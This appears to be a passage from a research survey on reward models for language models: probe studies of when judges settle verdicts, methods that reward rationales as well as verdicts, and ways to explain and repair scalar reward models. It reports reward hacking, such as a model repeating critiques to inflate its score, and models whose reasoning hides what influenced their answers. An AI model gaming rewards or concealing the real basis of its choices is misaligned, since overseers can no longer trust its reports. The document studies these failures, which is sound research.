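Two studies examined judges that write their reasons first, but both read the activations too late to test whether the judge had settled on a verdict before writing them. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict whether a judge would change its verdict if the two responses were swapped. Four small judges wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score and a one-word verdict. Probes on the activations just before the verdict predicted these reversals with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.85, better than a predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the probabilities of the two verdicts and the responses' lengths.

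The judge's internal state therefore contained a warning that was absent from those simpler signals. A developer could use it to decide which comparisons to rerun in the other order. But this state came after the judge had written its reasons, so the warning could have come from the reasoning itself.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) is the closest probe study of purpose-trained models. Its judges included the J1 family, which developers trained to reason before giving a verdict. The probes read the last token and estimated how likely the verdict was to be correct. For the largest J1 judge, on questions with a known answer, the probe's estimates were off by 1.8 percentage points on average, compared with 7.4 for the judge's stated confidence. On RewardBench, which is easier, the stated confidence was more accurate, off by 7.8 points compared with 14.0 for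 the probe. The judge's words and its internal state can evidently differ, but these results don't show when the verdict formed.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined the probabilities at the verdict word to find out whether judges had considered the verdict "conflicting" before choosing another one. These probabilities were uninformative because the judges had already committed to a verdict in the reasoning above it. A probe therefore has to read the activations before the critique to detect a decision made before the writing begins, and at several points within the critique to detect one that changes along the way.

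### When the written work may decide

A reward model can't easily settle some verdicts before it writes the rationale. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it has to produce a word. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result and continue from there. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite theoretical work showing that this lets a model compute things it otherwise couldn't.

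Suppose response A gives 47 × 86 as 4,042, response B gives 4,032, and a small reward model can't do the multiplication without writing out the steps. It may lean toward B at first because B sounds more confident. In its critique it writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, adds them to get 4,042, and chooses A. The same could happen when it counts the words in a response or traces a program line by line. A large model could do this multiplication at once, but it would reach the same limit on a longer one.

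The results in general language models partly fit this account. Reasoning raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65% to 90% on the logic questions but made almost no difference on anachronisms. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models also followed the hint least often in algebra. Similarly, writing a rationale helps reward models much more on mathematics and code than on chat.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that written reasoning strongly affected the decisions of a model that navigates from images. When the researchers replaced the reasoning and left the images and instructions unchanged, the model's navigation F1 score fell from 72% to 12%. The score fell by a similar amount when the replacement was plausible reasoning with the wrong conclusion, so the model wasn't just reacting to strange text. The model could have checked the replacement against the images but mostly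 followed it.

This shows that text supplied by someone else can control a model's decision. The anachronism results suggest that a model's own text may usually agree with the decision it would have made anyway.

A reward model may also need to write less reasoning than a problem's difficulty suggests, because the responses it compares often already contain the reasoning. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained a small model to read several candidate solutions and give a final answer. During reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning shrank quickly, often to a repetition of the required format, and a version trained without reasoning was only slightly less accurate. The paper attributes this to the candidate solutions, which left less for the model to work out. The same could be true of a reward model comparing two full proofs, but one comparing two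 bare answers would have to do the reasoning itself.

### An experiment that would separate these cases

An obvious starting point is the test in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns it into a score. Let *p_k* be the probability of the model's answer after the first *k* tokens of its reasoning, and *p_T* the probability after all *T* of them. The score averages the difference between them over every cutoff:

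$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If a reward model gives A a 95% chance throughout the rationale, the score is zero. If it gives A 50% until it has worked out 4,042 and 99% afterward, the score is higher, and a plot of *p_k* shows at which step the probability changed.

Cutting text has side effects, though. *CRoS* (2026) points out that it confounds the contribution of the reasoning with the loss of whatever information the missing part contained. It can also disrupt a format that the model depends on. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model that decides whether to intervene did so almost every time once researchers removed its reasoning. Tests with neutral filler showed that the disrupted format accounted for much of this. Restoring the first half of the real reasoning then moved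 the decisions back toward the original ones, so the content also had a modest but reliable effect.

A better experiment would test one critique-writing reward model on some pairs that differ in tone or style and others where the verdict depends on a calculation. The experimenter would train a probe to predict the verdict from activations recorded before the critique is written, then change the critique and those activations separately. The table shows the expected results.

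| Change | Verdict settled early | Early leaning, open to revision | Written work decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the critique with neutral filler | Stays the same | Usually stays the same | Becomes close to a guess |
| Alter one decisive step in the critique | Stays the same | Changes if the leaning was weak | Follows the altered step |
| Steer the early activations toward the other response, but keep the original critique | Changes | Sometimes changes | Stays the same |

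In the multiplication example, the experimenter could change 282 to 272 and let the model continue. The total would become 4,032, and a reward model that relied on its written work would switch to B. A model that had already settled on A would keep that verdict, perhaps after correcting the figure. Since a correction could also come from careful checking, the experimenter would need to test whether the model corrects errors that favor its early choice as often as errors that count against it.

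If the experimenter steers the activations before the critique and lets the model write a new one, the verdict could change because of the new text or because of the steering's remaining effect on the activations. To separate the two, the experimenter could copy the new critique into a fresh run without steering. If the verdict changes there too, the text was enough to change it.

Pairs where the probe confidently predicts one verdict but the model gives the other would also be worth reading in full. Some of these mismatches would just be probe errors. In others, the model may have changed its verdict while writing the critique, which should then contain the point that caused the change. To check, the experimenter could delete that point and see whether the model returns to the predicted verdict.

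## Does training on reasons make rationales more trustworthy?

Most generative reward models learn from their verdicts alone. In 2026, four papers described ways to reward the reasons as well, and in each case the rationales became more like reference reasons. That makes them more useful to a reader, since they contain more of what a careful person would mention. It doesn't show whether they are faithful, because the new rewards depend only on the text and the verdict, which don't reveal how the model got from the responses to its choice.

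### What happens to reasons that earn nothing

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* trained reward models on HelpSteer3 in two ways that differed only in the reward. One version was rewarded for the right verdict, and the other for the right verdict together with reasons that matched the annotators'. The two versions earned nearly identical verdict rewards during training. Before training, the model recovered 25% of the annotators' reasons. Verdict-only training lowered this to 21%, and training on both raised it to 37%. On creative writing, which different annotators judged, verdict-only training lowered the share recovered from 24% to 17%.

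The four-point fall on HelpSteer3 is modest, but the kinds of reasons the model gave changed far more. DeepSeek-R1 checked each reason for seven flaws. Under verdict-only training, the share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. More reasons dealt only with style, and more made claims that nobody could check against the responses. The untrained model usually cited the exact location of an error, while the trained one more often wrote something like "the code has a logical error".

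The researchers think the model stops checking the responses carefully and relies on simpler signals because careful checking rarely changes a reward that has only two values. They also suggest that the model often picks the winner first and praises it afterward. This is a guess based on the model's text, since a model could compare two responses thoroughly and still write only praise.

Other experiments partly confirm the decline. When Lai and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B verdict-only training, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed (87.9% to 88.1%), but the share of correct verdicts with failed reasons rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. The share rose by similar amounts on their other two benchmarks. But for the smaller Qwen3-8B, the same training changed the share by about two points at most, and in one case the share fell.

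Vocabulary shows the same tendency. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model rewarded only for its verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while a model also rewarded for its reasons used 4,436. The first favored "comprehensive" and "clear", and the second more often wrote "incorrect" and "unusable". When a critique calls a response "incorrect", a developer can look for the error, but "comprehensive" may only mean that the response is long.

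### Four ways to reward a reason

The reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is a product. The verdict counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model lists its reasons in order of importance, and a second model matches them to the annotators' checklist. If *h* is the number of human reasons, *m_k* is 1 when the model's *k*-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and *P_k* is the share of the first *k* reasons that match, then

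$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Suppose the annotators made four complaints and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. Dividing the sum, 1 + 2/3, by four gives a reward of about 0.42 for a correct verdict. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the sum is 1/4 + 2/5 and the reward is only about 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero in both cases.

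When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts contradicted its reasoning because the reward didn't depend on the verdict. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict ensures that the model gets nothing for listing good reasons when its verdict is wrong.

Lai and colleagues propose a stricter and simpler method, R-Align. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and a meta-judge approves the reasons, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to use as the meta-judge during training, so they used the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Its decisions matched Gemini's with an F1 of 0.84 to 0.91, depending on the benchmark.

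Under R-Align, a correct verdict with failed reasons earns no more than a wrong verdict. The other two methods instead treat good reasons as a bonus:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\lambda q & \text{if the verdict is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \end{cases}$$

Here *q* measures the quality of the critique, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus.

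In RM-NLHF, the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, GPT-5-mini picks out the core arguments, those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves, in both the human comment and the model's critique. If the F1 score for the overlap between the two sets is above 0.5, *q* is 1; otherwise it is 0.

The researchers had first measured overlap by recall, the share of human arguments that the critique covers. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its chance of matching them all, and its benchmark results got worse. F1 also penalizes arguments that don't match, but in long training runs the model began repeating the same critique, and the reward for reasons rose while the reward for verdicts fell. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini to check for repetition before scoring. A reward for good reasons can itself be hacked, and these two cases were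 easy to notice because the text looked odd.

Few preference datasets include human comments. For comparisons without them, RM-NLHF trains a scalar model to predict the bonus, and keeps updating it as the critiques change. This model judges the critiques on those comparisons without explaining its scores.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace that number with something people can read. They start with 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 have human comments. Their training works as follows:

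1. A strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns the human comments into short lists of key points that a good critique should cover. A helper model, the list writer, learns to write such lists from the request and the two responses alone.
2. A second helper, the verifier, learns to label each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique.
3. The reward model writes eight judgments of each pair. Those with the right verdict earn the bonus, with λ set to 0.5.
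4. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the reward model gets one of its critiques back, along with the key points and their labels, and tries again. A new judgment with the right verdict replaces the old one.
5. The list writer keeps learning. Its own reward is higher when its key points rank critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones.

With *m* points matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the quality score is

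$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that matches three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67, so a correct verdict earns 1.33. Omitting the last point instead of getting it wrong would raise the score to 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

A weakness of the fourth step is that the model can correct its answer just by switching sides. It isn't told which response is better, but there are only two, and it has already chosen the wrong one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't by itself guarantee better evidence, though the quality of the new critique still affects the size of its reward.

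The table compares what each method gives for a correctly formatted judgment.

| Training method | Right verdict, reasons match | Right verdict, no reasons match | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checklist score × verdict | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R-Align | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RM-NLHF | 1 + λ | 1 | 0 |
| EnGRICH | Up to 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

None of these methods gives credit for good reasons followed by a wrong verdict. RM-NLHF tested giving such credit, and average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 62.8%, compared with 63.4% for the normal method.

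### Did the rationales, verdicts and policies improve?

All four methods made the rationales more like the references. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, and 98.7% cited specific evidence. The reward nearly guarantees this, because the checklists contain specific points and leave out general praise.

It is less clear how well the improvement carries over to other material. The model's recovery of human reasons improved by 12 points on HelpSteer3, which it had trained on, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. Some of what it learned may be the habits of HelpSteer3's annotators. However, verdict-only training had led to a seven-point drop on creative writing, so rewarding reasons at least prevented that loss.

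R-Align substantially reduced the share of correct verdicts that had failed reasons. For the 14-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, that share was 46.9% after verdict-only training and 29.2% after R-Align. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both training and testing and also did the final grading, so the drop could mean that the model became better at giving valid reasons or that it learned to give reasons more like Gemini's.

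Li and colleagues also removed only the bonus for reasons from their method. The share of correct verdicts whose core arguments didn't match the human comment rose from 17.1% to 25.8% for a reward model built on Gemma 3 12B, and from 28.1% to 34.2% for one built on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5, which was neither the teacher nor the verifier in training, judged whether the arguments matched.

Accuracy mostly rose too, but by very different amounts. Compared with verdict-only training, the product reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench and from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench. A 30-billion-parameter model also improved on both, most in chat on RM-Bench and in code on JudgeBench, while its mathematics scores stayed about the same. R-Align added 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 for its larger model. In the other five comparisons, accuracy changed by less than one point,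 and in one of them it fell by 0.1.

The gain from RM-NLHF is smaller than its paper suggests. The paper gives the 7-billion-parameter model an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the reward for reasons. But the seven scores in its table average 63.4%, which cuts the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9.

Li and colleagues retrained two of the earlier methods alongside their own. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

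| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Checklist score × verdict | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Here the earlier methods did no better, or barely better, than verdict-only training. The product reward needs human comments, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons. It did about as well as verdict-only training did with five times the data, so the result counts only weakly against it. RM-NLHF used all 60,000, so its result is more discouraging. These are small models, however, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

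The results most relevant to developers, those for trained policies, mostly favor rewarding reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a policy scored 69.1% on creative writing when its reward model had trained on both reasons and verdicts, and 62.0% when it had trained on verdicts alone. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers suggest that creative requests often contain implicit constraints, such as required elements, that a reward model has to check.

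Policies trained with R-Align reward models averaged higher over eight benchmarks than those trained with verdict-only reward models, scoring 59.7 instead of 57.6 with the smaller reward model and 61.7 instead of 59.4 with the larger. With the smaller reward model, R-Align preserved more of the policy's mathematical ability but less of its ability to follow precise instructions. The policy's score on IFBench, which tests the latter, fell from 32.0 before training to 26.9 with R-Align, compared with 30.3 with the verdict-only model.

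The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of direct comparisons with a policy trained on a verdict-only reward model and lost 39.4%, averaged across four AI judges. The gap was wide with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge (57.7% to 34.4%) and narrow with Kimi K2.5 (47.2% to 41.6%). The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter responses, so it didn't win by writing more.

That advantage mostly disappeared when Li and colleagues used their reruns to train policies. On creative writing, the policy trained with RM-NLHF scored 19.7%, the verdict-only policy 19.2%, and the policy trained with EnGRICH 21.4%. EnGRICH also led on IFEval, another test of instruction following, with 87.1% compared with 83.7% for verdict-only training.

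### Who supplies the right reasons?

Human comments are the most likely to give the actual reasons for a human preference, although annotators may also leave out what decided their choice. These comments are expensive to collect, and they reflect the people who wrote them. The RM-NLHF paper warns that comments from HelpSteer3 may not transfer to groups with different tastes, such as people in other regions or cultures.

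The same researchers tested whether a strong model could judge critiques without human comments. They labeled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and asked several models to do the same. GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when it judged the critique directly, and 86% when it compared the critique's core arguments with the human comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is tiny, but the large differences suggest that a model judging critiques by itself is a poor source of rewards.

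A strong model can also process what people wrote. GPT-5 made the checklists for the product reward, Qwen3.7-Max made the key points for EnGRICH, and Gemini 3 Pro merged the HelpSteer3 comments for R-Align. Each step changes the content a little. When annotators disagreed, Gemini was instructed to favor those who pointed out objective errors over those who expressed a taste, and to make its verdict agree with the majority. The merged rationale may therefore be more sensible and show more agreement than the original comments.

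Most of the comparisons in R-Align's training data had no human comments. For these, Lai and colleagues had Gemini justify the correct label, as they did for two of their benchmarks.

A rationale made this way is an after-the-fact justification, because the label existed before the text. Gemini also isn't given the annotator's reason for choosing that response. Suppose an annotator skimmed two correct answers and picked the longer one. Gemini will write the most respectable justification for that choice, probably that the longer answer is more complete. The reward model is then rewarded for picking the longer answer and calling it complete. The reward model in the earlier example, which preferred long responses and described them as "thorough", showed the same pattern, but here the model is explicitly trained to do this.

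Such a rationale can still be true. If a label marks the correct solution to an algebra problem, Gemini can usually find the actual error in the other one, and learning to look for such errors will improve a reward model. The risk of a false rationale is greatest when the label is wrong or reflects an unstated preference. A developer could reduce this risk by first having the strong model judge each pair without the label, and keeping its rationale only if its verdict matches the label. RM-R1 did roughly this for about three quarters of its sample judgments, and showed a model the right answer only for the rest.

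EnGRICH falls in between. Its list writer writes key points without access to the label. But on the 48,000 comparisons without human comments, it learns to favor points that separate critiques with right verdicts from critiques with wrong ones. If annotators often picked responses for their length, points that favor long responses will separate those critiques well, however the points are worded.

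### Better reasons are not necessarily the real ones

If a reward model always chooses the longer response, training it to match the annotators' reasons could change how it chooses, or it could just teach the model to write the complaints annotators usually make about short responses. Writing those complaints can earn the full reward under all four methods whenever the longer response is better. The meta-judge or verifier receives only the responses and the critique, which don't show that length decided the verdict. In EnGRICH, the researchers also remove the verdict from the critique before the verifier receives it.

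The failed experiment with rewarding reasons alone shows that a model can write reasons without basing its verdicts on them. The model wrote the reasons annotators would have written, but its verdicts contradicted them, which made the problem visible. Also rewarding correct verdicts removes the contradiction, but the verdicts could still come from something other than the reasons.

R-Align's results are weak evidence in the same direction. On PPE-Preference, the larger model got 65.7% of verdicts right with either kind of training, but R-Align cut failed reasons from 45.7% to 26.9%. The two models may have been right about different pairs, so this doesn't prove that only the writing changed.

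Some of these rewards also discourage honesty. Under the product reward, a model whose first three reasons match three of the annotators' four complaints gets 0.75. If length was the most important factor and the model truthfully lists it first, the matching reasons move to second, third and fourth place, and the reward drops to (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 0.48. EnGRICH is less strict because it ignores anything that isn't among its key points. R-Align's meta-judge might also pass a rationale that lists a preference for length alongside the reference reason. None of the four methods gives any extra reward for the admission.

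Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found some evidence that graders give higher ratings to responses that hide what influenced the answer. They added cues, such as a professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and collected cases where a reasoning model switched to the suggested answer. They sampled the model ten more times on these questions to get pairs of responses with the same final answer, one that described the cue's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, then rated each response separately from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the response that hid the influence higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which of three reasoning models wrote the responses.

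GPT-4o couldn't detect that the cue had changed the answer. A response that argues smoothly for option B looks better than one that leans toward A and then defers to a professor. In a few prompts, the user had asked the model not to be swayed, so admitting the cue's influence meant admitting a failure, but the preference for concealment also appeared for cues without that instruction. Length could also explain the preference, since picking the shorter response would have favored the concealing one 69% to 82% of the time.

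The experiment is limited as evidence about reward models because Chua and Evans had no access to the ones companies use, and instead prompted a general model with a one-line instruction. The responses were also answers to questions, not rationales for a score. A meta-judge that checks for particular points may be less influenced by how confident a text sounds. But like GPT-4o, it rewards an account of a decision without information about how the model made it.

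If graders push models toward concealment, verdict-only training might improve faithfulness even as it makes the reasons less like people's. Chua and Evans suggest something similar for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, trained mainly on whether its answers were correct, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but was trained in the more usual way, did so in 7%. The two models differ in other ways, and R1 did much worse with some other cues. When a user asked "Are you sure?", none of the models reliably acknowledged that the question had changed their answer.

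A reward model trained on reasons might therefore write excellent critiques but mention fewer of the odd influences on its scores than a model trained only on verdicts, even if the latter writes vague praise. Nobody seems to have measured both the quality of the critiques and how fully they report such influences in the same reward models.

### What better policies prove

Supporters of rewarding reasons have a good argument that the training changes verdicts as well as writing. If it had changed only the writing, the verdicts would have kept their old flaws and the policies would have kept exploiting them, but the policies improved in all four papers. The cleanest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that removing only the reward for reasons lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 68.2% for the Gemma model and from 69.2% to 66.9% for the Qwen model.

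This is good evidence that the models did more than recite. A human comment that a response exceeds the word limit gives the reward model information that the bare label doesn't. A model that learns to check limits will make better choices and also write about limits, and those rationales are probably closer to the truth than "more comprehensive" was.

Part of the gain may also come from the model getting more feedback from the same data. When all eight judgments of a pair have the right verdict, verdict-only training rewards them equally, so the model learns nothing from that pair. With a bonus for reasons, the eight still get different rewards, and the model can learn from them. That could improve its general ability to judge, because writing reasons and choosing a verdict share parts of the network, even if the verdict didn't depend on the written reasons.

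Training on reasons can also improve a reward model's verdicts while leaving its rationales incomplete. Suppose, with invented figures, that response length accounted for 70% of a model's preferences before training and accuracy for 30%. Training on reasons reverses the proportions, and the rationales now discuss only accuracy. The policy trained with this model improves, and the rationales are more faithful than before. But they omit the remaining 30% influence of length, so readers can't see it, and a policy can still exploit it.

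Researchers could test this by training one copy of a base model on reasons and another on verdicts alone, then giving both the same cue test. If the copy trained on reasons stops reacting to the cue, its verdicts have become sounder. If it still reacts but mentions the cue more often than the verdict-only copy, its rationales have become more faithful. If it still reacts but mentions the cue less often, the training has taught it to hide the influence. The published policy results can't distinguish the last two outcomes, because a policy trains on the score, not the rationale.

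### Training for faithfulness directly

Researchers have also tried to train for faithfulness, mostly in models that answer questions. Chua and Evans list several methods from before 2025. Some reward a causal link between the reasoning steps and the answer. Others split the reasoning into smaller steps that can be checked separately. One trains a model to answer related questions consistently with its earlier explanation, and another trains models to predict their own behavior in new situations, which they usually do poorly without such training.

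An earlier method by Chua and others trains a model to reason the same way whether or not a misleading cue is present. For a reward model, that would mean showing it the same pair with the "expert" label on response A, on response B and on neither, and rewarding it for giving the same judgment each time. If this works, the label no longer affects the judgment, so the rationale doesn't have to mention it. The method is attractive for influences that a developer has already identified and wants to remove.

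A developer could reward the model for disclosing the influences that remain. The reward model would judge a pair with and without a cue, and if its verdict changed, a rationale that named the cue would earn a bonus. If the verdict stayed the same, naming the cue as a reason would bring a penalty, so that the model couldn't earn the bonus by listing every possible influence. Unlike a comparison with reference reasons, this reward would depend on what actually changed the verdict. The model might learn to name only the kinds of cue used in training, so the developer would have to test it on kinds it had never seen.

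Asking for disclosure doesn't seem to be enough. When Chua and Evans told ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, the models didn't mention cues significantly more often. Training on examples had a larger effect. A version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1 described the professor's influence in 48% of cases, while the original almost never did. But it described the influence of a less obvious cue, a black square beside one of the options, in only 9% of cases, compared with 25% for R1.

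## Can a scalar reward model be explained without making it write?

Developers can explain a scalar reward model's scores without making it write. They can edit a response and see how the score changes, train a second model to propose reasons, or examine the reward model's activations. People who argue for written rationales usually compare them with a score alone, but the fair comparison is with a score that a developer has investigated using these tools.

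### Reasons proposed by a second model

*RewardExplainer* leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate language model, the explainer. The explainer sees a prompt, two responses and which one scored higher, then proposes short reasons for the gap. Each reason names one behavior, such as using bullet points, that a small edit could add or remove.

The explainer first learns to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. It then proposes reasons for 4,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers test them against the reward model:

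1. A language model checks that the behavior is clear in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the other, and marks the phrases that show it.
2. A language model adds the behavior to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both edited versions. A reason passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.
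4. The explainer trains on the results, so that it becomes more likely to propose the kinds of reasons that passed.

In one test case, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is v = −1. Both responses are wrong. One works through several steps to reach v = 24 and scores 4.8, while the other just states v = 4 and scores 2.4. The explainer's first reason for the difference is that the higher-scored response explains its solution step by step. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6, which put it below the short one. This shows developers that the reward model can reward worked steps even when they lead to a wrong answer.

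Two other reasons passed for the same pair, and removing those behaviors lowered the score by 0.5 and 1.0. The three reductions add up to about 5.1, more than twice the original gap of 2.4. The reasons evidently overlap, so a developer can't treat them as shares of the gap.

The researchers evaluated the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each pair. The table gives the results for one target, FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. The explainer used for these results has 4 billion parameters.

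| Source of the reasons | Addition raised the score | Removal lowered the score | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contrastive method | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before training on test results | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Training on the test results helped. The same explainer also beat GPT-4o on two other reward models, but by smaller margins (41.4% to 35.0% and 42.9% to 38.1%).

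Even so, slightly more than half of the trained explainer's reasons for FsfairX failed at least one test. The tests were also lenient, because any change in the right direction counted, however small. If the edits only moved the score up or down at random, a reason would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

The reasons did much better on a measure that doesn't involve editing. An AI judge received one reason and the two responses, and had to pick the response that fitted the reason better. It picked the higher-scored response 91.6% of the time. So the explainer nearly always described a real difference between the responses, but often one that didn't affect the score in both tests. A reader without the test results couldn't tell which reasons those were, and readers of a reward model's own rationale have the same problem.

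### When the rewrite changes too much

A reason can also pass because the edit changed something else. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks why waves are always on land. The lower-scored response ends with an irrelevant question about whether there are water waves on the moon. The proposed reason was that the higher-scored response invites the user to specify a type of wave. To add such an invitation, the rewriter replaced the moon question with one about types of wave, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7. The rise could come from the new question or from the loss of the old one. Removing the invitation from the higher-scored response lowered its score by only 0.3.

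Two AI judges, one of which had written the edits, rated a sample of them above 9 out of 10 on average for making the intended change and preserving the rest. The method also compares each edit with the original text, the same comparison that misled researchers in the case of the film review with typos. Requiring a reason to pass both tests offers some protection. A rewriter that tidies every text it edits will tend to raise the score both when it adds a behavior and when it removes one, so the reason fails the second test.

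### Using the reasons to repair a reward model

The *RewardExplainer* researchers also used the explainer to look for biases. They took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept a reason only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 merged and filtered what remained. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this left six patterns:

- padding;
- polished or technical wording;
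- repeating the user's own details;
- adding related topics nobody asked about;
- assertive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

Some of these are subtle. The paper's example of assertive wording replaces "can" with "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

To reduce the biases, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses that people had rejected so that they showed one of the patterns. They kept a pair only if a second check found that the preferred response was still better. They then mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and continued training each reward model on the mix. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks that test resistance to superficial features.

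| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

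On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement for every model. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where they added about five points for FsfairX and four for RM-Mistral. They added almost nothing for Skywork, which started higher. General judging ability, measured on JudgeBench, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 for the other two.

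The explanations therefore helped repair two of the three models. The researchers didn't train a policy with the repaired models, so it is unclear whether the repairs would reduce reward hacking. They also didn't try repairing the models with biases that GPT-4o proposed without edit tests, which might have worked nearly as well.

### Earlier methods based on editing

The contrastive method in the first table comes from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). It starts from a fixed list of 15 qualities, such as correctness, verbosity and harmlessness. For each quality, GPT-4o makes the preferred response worse and the rejected one better, and the researchers record which changes reverse the reward model's choice.

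In one example, two small reward models scored a response that protected the privacy of a phone number's owner above one that tried to identify the owner. The first model reversed its ranking when the higher-scoring response was made less assertive, less relevant or less appropriate in manner, among other changes. The second, trained on data about harmful requests, reversed its ranking only when that response was made less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a better basis for its choice. A generative reward model could have written the same rationale about privacy for both choices.

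The method can't find a preference outside its list, and sometimes it finds no explanation. On long responses, it found changes that reversed the choice from both sides in only 33% of comparisons. Its low score in the *RewardExplainer* table is partly due to how that paper used it. GPT-4o picked three qualities from the list for each pair, and broad labels such as "clarity" are hard to turn into one precise edit.

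Reber and colleagues instead estimate the average effect of a quality over a whole dataset, using the double rewrites described earlier. Their method can correct a false belief about a model, although it doesn't explain any single score. In several leading reward models of the time, longer responses scored much higher on average, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers changed only the length. Much of the apparent length bias came from other features of the long responses. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs only about $60 at 2024 prices.

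This method only works for qualities that a rewriter can sensibly change. When GPT-4o was asked to give a negative tone to a neutral question about folding clothes, it wrote about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". A change in score after an edit like that is weak evidence of how the reward model scores tone.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

The biggest weakness of a fixed list is that someone has to think of each entry. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models suggest the entries. One model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests features that might be raising the scores. Other models then write versions of the responses with and without each feature. The search looks for features that raise the reward but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a stand-in for human judgment, dislikes. It keeps the most promising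 features, generates variations of them and repeats the process.

The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words when users asked for opinions on politics. The search found this by accident, after a typo in one sampled response led to the hypothesis that the reward model favored responses with spelling errors. That hypothesis was wrong, but a later variation about extra spacing was correct.

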